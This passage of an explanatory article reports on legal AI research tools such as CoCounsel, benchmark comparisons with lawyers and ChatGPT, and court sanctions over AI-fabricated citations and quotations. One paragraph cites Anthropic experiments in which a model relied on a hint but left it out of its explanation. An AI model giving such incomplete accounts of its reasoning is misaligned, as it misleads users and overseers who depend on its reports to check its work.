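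Neither study tested CoCounsel. Magesh and colleagues say they did not assess how well it drafts legal memos, but they quote Casetext's 2023 claim that it "does not make up facts" among the promises for which they had seen no clear evidence.

The Westlaw tool is the original CoCounsel's closest relative in the study, but Thomson Reuters had trouble explaining how the two were related. On June 13, 2024, it told Artificial Lawyer that AI-Assisted Research "leverages innovation in Casetext". The next day it said that none of CoCounsel's technology was part of the tool, and then that Casetext's innovations had reached the tool through a shared development platform. It added that the CoCounsel it had bought no longer existed, and that no case-law product had that name. By August, Dahn was calling AI-Assisted Research a "CoCounsel skill". A lawyer who read Arredondo's defense of CoCounsel that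 fall could easily have thought he meant the product with the 33 percent rate. The study's results neither confirm nor refute what he said about the original, and are only indirect evidence of how such a system performs.

### One opinion, four checks

*A first-hand experience with AI legal software* (Ehrlich, 2023) is the best outside account of the original CoCounsel. Jeffrey Ehrlich, a California appellate lawyer who works alone, described using it for three months, mostly for research memos. One memo gave him exactly the answer he wanted, from a published opinion of the California Court of Appeal. He was elated, then puzzled, because he happened to know that the California Supreme Court had reversed that decision.

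Four checks are relevant to such an opinion. The first is whether the case exists. This one did, and a link to the database is enough to prove it. If the lawyers in *Mata* had needed such a link for every case, they could not have cited *Varghese*, because it did not exist.

The next question is whether a quotation appears in the case. Ehrlich does not mention one, but if the memo had quoted the opinion, CoCounsel's software could have compared the quotation with the text and correctly passed it, because a later reversal does not change what the lower court wrote. The link alone does not check the quotation, but it lets a lawyer do so in seconds.

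The third check is whether the case supports the proposition. According to Ehrlich, it did, and he could tell because he knew the case. When a decision is unfamiliar, a link helps the lawyer find it, but somebody still has to read enough to separate the court's ruling from the arguments the court describes. The Westlaw tool failed to separate them in the Second Life case.

The last check is whether the decision is still good law. Ehrlich's opinion failed this check because it had been reversed. The reversal came later, in another document, so nothing in the opinion could have warned him, and catching it takes a citator. Ehrlich wrote that this was "not an isolated example" and that CoCounsel either did not run such a check or ran it unreliably. This is surprising, since Casetext had its own citator. Ehrlich could not see where the process failed, and he noted that Casetext was updating the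 product while he used it.

A citator can give a case a positive symbol even when the case describes a rule that has since been overruled. In a preliminary trial, Magesh and colleagues got an answer on abortion law from Lexis+ AI that cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned, and the citator marked it as positive. But the answer relied on that decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A lawyer therefore has to check the authority behind the rule as well as the cited case.

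The ABA Journal wrote that the tool Ehrlich tested did not hallucinate but did cite a reversed opinion. Magesh and colleagues would have counted that citation as a hallucination. Either way, a lawyer who relied on it would have misstated California law to a judge, even though the link led to a real opinion.

Ehrlich concluded that some of CoCounsel's memos were reliable and others less so, and that he could not tell which were which without doing more research. He thought it might still save time as a first step before searching Westlaw, but it was not worth $500 a month to him, and he canceled. Dahn likewise wrote that lawyers would have to check every answer from the Westlaw tool, even if errors fell to 1 percent. He admitted that when an answer is entirely wrong, reading the sources it cites does not always reveal the mistake. He also rejected *Mata* as a standard for judging research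 products, because the lawyer in that case had read none of the cases he cited.

### A distinction with a price

Arredondo had a commercial reason to insist that CoCounsel was not a chatbot. Thomson Reuters had paid $650 million for Casetext, and by 2024 he was the vice president in charge of CoCounsel. It cost about $200 a month in early 2024, roughly ten times as much as a ChatGPT subscription, so a lawyer who saw no difference in reliability would have had little reason to buy it. The podcast interviews in which he explained its safeguards were also publicity. Legal Current's *Podcast Highlights*, on Thomson Reuters' blog, promoted them as part of CoCounsel's first anniversary.

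Arredondo has a stake in CoCounsel, but people without one drew the same distinction. Nick Hafen of Brigham Young University told the ABA Journal that retrieval "significantly reduces errors" but does not eliminate hallucinations, and that users still need to confirm the output. That is an informed opinion, but the Stanford researchers measured the effect and also found fewer hallucinations than with GPT-4 alone. Their result is stronger support because they were trying to challenge the vendors' claims, although it varies greatly between products.

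Arredondo was also franker on the podcast than his company's advertising, saying that the technology was "not near human level" for important legal reasoning. He said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "substantially," but his commercial interest shows more in his failure to say how many remained. A buyer could not work out the number from a promise that the links were real.

Lawyers needed that number to meet the duties Arredondo wanted them to rely on. The New York and California state bars had told lawyers to understand the risks and benefits of the technology they use. Magesh and colleagues pointed out that this requires specific information about each tool, and that no legal AI company had yet provided it.

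## 2025 and 2026: better models, continued sanctions and Arredondo's move to court technology

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Arredondo returned to The Geek in Review with Joel Hron, the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters. He was excited about reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. These models can backtrack when an approach fails. Thomson Reuters had just used them in Deep Research, a CoCounsel feature that searches Westlaw, consults the KeyCite citator and follows leads from case to case. Arredondo thought such systems still guessed, but he expected them to read an entire litigation record and work out how to win the case without a trial.

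### "That tiger went tiger"

Arredondo thought "hallucination" was the wrong word because it suggests that a model normally has its senses and sometimes loses them. He borrowed Chris Rock's joke about a performing tiger that attacked its trainer. Rock said the tiger had not gone crazy and that "that tiger went tiger." A model predicts the next word whether it names a real case or invents one. Arredondo credited the objection to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He repeated it in an interview for Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), adding that only a human's judgment separates the good answers from the bad.

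This fits the statistical argument that even a model trained only on true statements will produce false ones. If true and false answers come from the same process, a lawyer can't recognize an invented case by how it reads and has to check it outside the model. But Arredondo said the guesses were becoming more accurate, and he thought lawyers could use them "with strict oversight".

Hron said that nobody could eliminate the risk. He explained that Deep Research tries to match each case it cites to a real one in Westlaw, and the user sees a bright blue link only if it succeeds. The system also shows KeyCite's warnings and has a tool for comparing what an answer claims with what the case says. This tool addresses the hardest check, whether a case supports the argument. However, the model determines when to use the tool, and Hron said there was no guarantee that it would do so correctly every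 time.

Users can also read the model's account of its research, but later in the interview Arredondo gave a reason for caution about such accounts. He described Anthropic experiments in which a model needed a hint to solve a problem but did not mention the hint in its explanation. A log of the cases Deep Research opened is therefore better evidence than the model's explanation of why it chose them.

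### Two baselines

When the hosts pressed them on errors, Arredondo asked how many human mistakes the software was catching. He wanted people to compare legal AI with both human lawyers and a general model used alone, or "just Anthropic out of the box". The second comparison is more awkward for a company like Thomson Reuters, because it shows what customers get for the extra money. Outperforming a general model had also become harder. The Stanford researchers had tested GPT-4 without any documents to consult, but by 2025 ChatGPT searched the web by default.

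Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a legal research comparison published that October, used both baselines. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions on US law with reference answers, and Vals AI later dropped one question as faulty. In July, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at a US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 percent and presentation for 10 percent.

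The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69. On accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80 percent, the same as the average of the three legal products. On sources, the legal products beat ChatGPT by an average of six points. That lead supports a weaker version of Arredondo's distinction, since a lawyer has to give a court sources as well as answers. When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, it reported this and then answered from its own knowledge. Arredondo had called that "freestyling" and designed CoCounsel to avoid it, but here it sometimes earned partial credit.

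The lawyers scored lower than the AI products but received fewer zeros. They lost points partly because their shorter answers left out elements the graders expected. In court, one disastrous answer can matter more than several incomplete ones. The scores don't show how often any product invented a case.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the most widely used research products were missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. In an earlier Vals AI study, according to Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, CoCounsel scored from 73.2 to 89.6 percent on four tasks, such as summarizing documents, and beat the lawyers by more than ten points on each. The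 four tasks did not include finding case law.

Two Vals AI tests from late 2026 compared general models with each other, so they don't update the comparison with legal products. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) has 262 questions on US immigration law, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 75.44 percent on October 28. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) described the other test, which covered 23 models on civil legal problems. The models met only 30 to 50 percent of the criteria for directing people to local services.

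Meanwhile, the companies behind the chatbots had begun selling legal products. Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in May 2026 with connections to Westlaw and CoCounsel, according to Activant Capital's *Legal AI* (2026). By October, Microsoft was the fourth large AI company in five months to enter the market, Ambrogi (2026) reported in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*. A lawyer can therefore tell little about a product's reliability from its brand, and needs to know what the product searches and whether anything checks its citations against a database of real decisions.

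Lawyers still need to verify citations when an AI tool can search the web. In *Douglas v. Deutsche Bank National Trust Co.*, a lawyer admitted finding cases with Google's AI search tool and not verifying them. The AI Incident Database records that four of the cases in the brief did not exist. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals struck the brief and referred the matter for disciplinary review.

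### CoCounsel in two court cases

In April 2025 Trent Copeland, a partner at the Los Angeles firm Ellis George, was preparing for a trial while helping with a brief in another case, *Lacey v. State Farm*. The brief asked for a review of documents that the insurer wanted to withhold. Copeland used AI for some of the research and emailed an outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, the other firm on the case, without telling them he had used it. They put the outline's citations into the brief, and nobody at either firm checked them.

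Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge overseeing the document dispute, wrote in his sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025) that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and at least two of the cases did not exist. When he asked about two citations, the lawyers removed them and sent back a brief that still had about half a dozen AI errors. Wilner struck the briefs, refused the relief the lawyers sought and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that the cited authorities had persuaded him, "or at least intrigued" him, until he looked them up.

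Copeland declared under penalty of perjury that he had used CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and the AI in Westlaw Precision. He did not know whether one of them had returned false information or he had miscopied something. Wilner blamed "various AI tools" without naming any, so nobody has established in court which tool invented the cases. Assie (*AI in Legal*, 2025) wrote for Thomson Reuters that the company's investigation had found no evidence that CoCounsel or Westlaw was the source. Thomson Reuters had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Assie did not explain how it had investigated. His denial covers only the invented cases, but the brief also contained false quotations from real ones.

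The source is clearer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a 40-year career, was representing a criminal defendant at public expense. The judges became suspicious when they saw that his main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the authorities he cited. His briefs also misstated two decisions, in one case claiming that the court had reversed a ruling it had upheld. Howe said a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which he had then spent six hours supplementing. He agreed that AI had produced the false quotations.

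The authorities were real, as Arredondo had said they would be in a tool tied to a legal database. The false quotations are more surprising, because the CoCounsel he described in 2023 looked up each quotation with conventional software. The judges did not examine whether the newer drafting feature ran such a check or gave a warning that Howe ignored. They held that citing real cases did not excuse him, and that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even when it comes from a trusted legal technology company. They removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

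### Whether lawyers check, and what it costs them

Both cases are evidence against the idea that lawyers will check if they know they must. Copeland had read the California State Bar's guidance on AI and understood that he had to double-check sources. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, reviewed a draft but assumed that somebody would check the citations before filing. His firm blocked CoCounsel for lawyers without special training, but that did not help when a trusted colleague emailed him the errors. Howe did not have the excuse of relying on a colleague. He spent hours on his draft but did not compare its quotations with the decisions.

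AI drafts can also be harder to review than human ones. Thomson Reuters gives the example of a system that adds a fourth element to a legal claim that has only three. A junior lawyer would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a supervisor may not look for it. In the same publication, Thomson Reuters calls it "unrealistic at scale" to verify every AI-generated citation and assertion by hand, yet also tells courts to verify all AI-generated citations independently. Both statements can be right if software, such as the products Thomson Reuters sells, does some of the checking.

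There is some evidence that it would have helped in *Lacey*. According to Assie, Westlaw's Quick Check found all the problems with the erroneous quotations when the company tried it afterwards. But somebody has to decide to run a checker, so in August 2025 Arredondo suggested "ambient" AI, which would work like a spell-checker and warn a lawyer about a fabricated or misquoted case without anyone uploading the brief. He also knew that lawyers misuse warnings. Some see a red KeyCite flag and stop reading, even if a later court overruled only one point in the decision. They could just as easily rely too much on the absence of a warning.

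How much of the time saved by AI goes into checking depends on what the lawyer checks. Software can look up 27 cases and their quotations quickly, but if a lawyer needed 15 minutes to confirm what each case held, that would take almost seven hours. Careful lawyers had to read the cases before AI existed too, and the tool can still save them time finding cases and writing a first draft. Inexperienced lawyers may gain less. Arredondo recommended that they start with a good treatise rather than ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar field. Reading the treatise takes longer but makes a false statement easier to notice.

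The number of known cases has kept rising. Vals AI counted more than 370 instances worldwide by October 2025 in which practitioners had filed AI-written material with false citations or incorrect analysis. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a broader database that includes people without lawyers. It had more than 1,353 cases by about May 2026, according to *AI Legal Tools in 2026*, published by the product comparison site AI Lawyer Tools Compared. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and some of its growth may come from judges checking filings more closely. It doesn't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because it doesn't include the total number of those filings.

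Charlotin told Thomson Reuters that people without lawyers would still be filing hallucinated citations in three years because anyone can ask a free chatbot to write a brief. Like Arredondo, he thinks the duty to check references already exists.

Courts have also become harsher. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, and AI Lawyer Tools Compared puts the penalty at $30,000. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that their briefs repeatedly attributed an invented quotation about frivolous claims to a real decision about calculating lawyers' fees. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a court found that Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor, had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations. It limited his punishment to a public reprimand because he had already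 suffered professionally. By that summer, courts were suspending lawyers and removing them from cases, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe.

### Judges' own errors and the move to Clio

Judges have made the same mistake. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a 2025 Georgia case, a judge trusted a draft by one side's lawyer and issued an order containing invented citations. Maura Grossman told Thomson Reuters that the rule was changing from "trust but verify" to "do not trust until verified." Arredondo had used the first phrase for CoCounsel in 2023.

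In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. In later letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals said one of his interns had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said one of his law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search service.

When Arredondo spoke to The Geek in Review that August, he worried most about appeal courts because their opinions bind later judges. He thinks writing is part of deciding, and he disliked the idea of a judge just reworking an AI's first draft. He had once felt the same about trial courts, but changed his mind after trial judges told him how much help they needed. He also noted that their rulings do not set binding precedent. An error in one is therefore less likely to spread, though it can still harm the people in the case.

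Arredondo left Thomson Reuters at the end of 2025. In February 2026 he told LawNext that he was building a Lego Death Star with his daughter and looking after his well-being. He also spent several months at Cornell's Legal Information Institute, using language models to annotate the US code of conduct for judges with Jewish, Islamic and Catholic writings on judicial ethics.

His next employer was Clio, which sells software for running law firms and had bought the legal research company vLex for $1 billion in 2025. LawSites reported that he would start on August 31, 2026 as senior vice president for the judiciary, in charge of a new line of products for courts. On August 20, Thomson Reuters (2026) released a new CoCounsel that lets lawyers do research and produce a first draft of a brief in one workflow.

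Arredondo's main concern in the new job was the volume of filings. He estimated that about three billion tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, would reach court dockets on a single Monday. He pointed to research suggesting a double-digit increase in filings by people without lawyers, and said lawyers were filing more too, partly because AI makes it easier. Some state judges have no clerk to help them read the filings. More filings also mean more citations to check, and when lawyers don't check their own, the work falls to opponents and judges.

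He wanted to give judges a product designed for them rather than for lawyers. Thomson Reuters had been advertising "fiduciary-grade" AI, which Steptoe describes as AI that grounds every output in verified content and links every citation to a source. Arredondo said that "judiciary grade" was "its own system". It would leave out features judges don't need, such as help with depositions or mergers, and would differ between trial and appeal courts. Clio added that such technology must protect judges' independence and impartiality. That will matter especially for Clio, because its customers include many of the lawyers who appear before those judges.

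When asked whether he was building AI to replace judges, Arredondo said "absolutely not", then added, "I don't see this fully replacing judges." The second statement is weaker and does not rule out the AI drafting that had worried him a year earlier.
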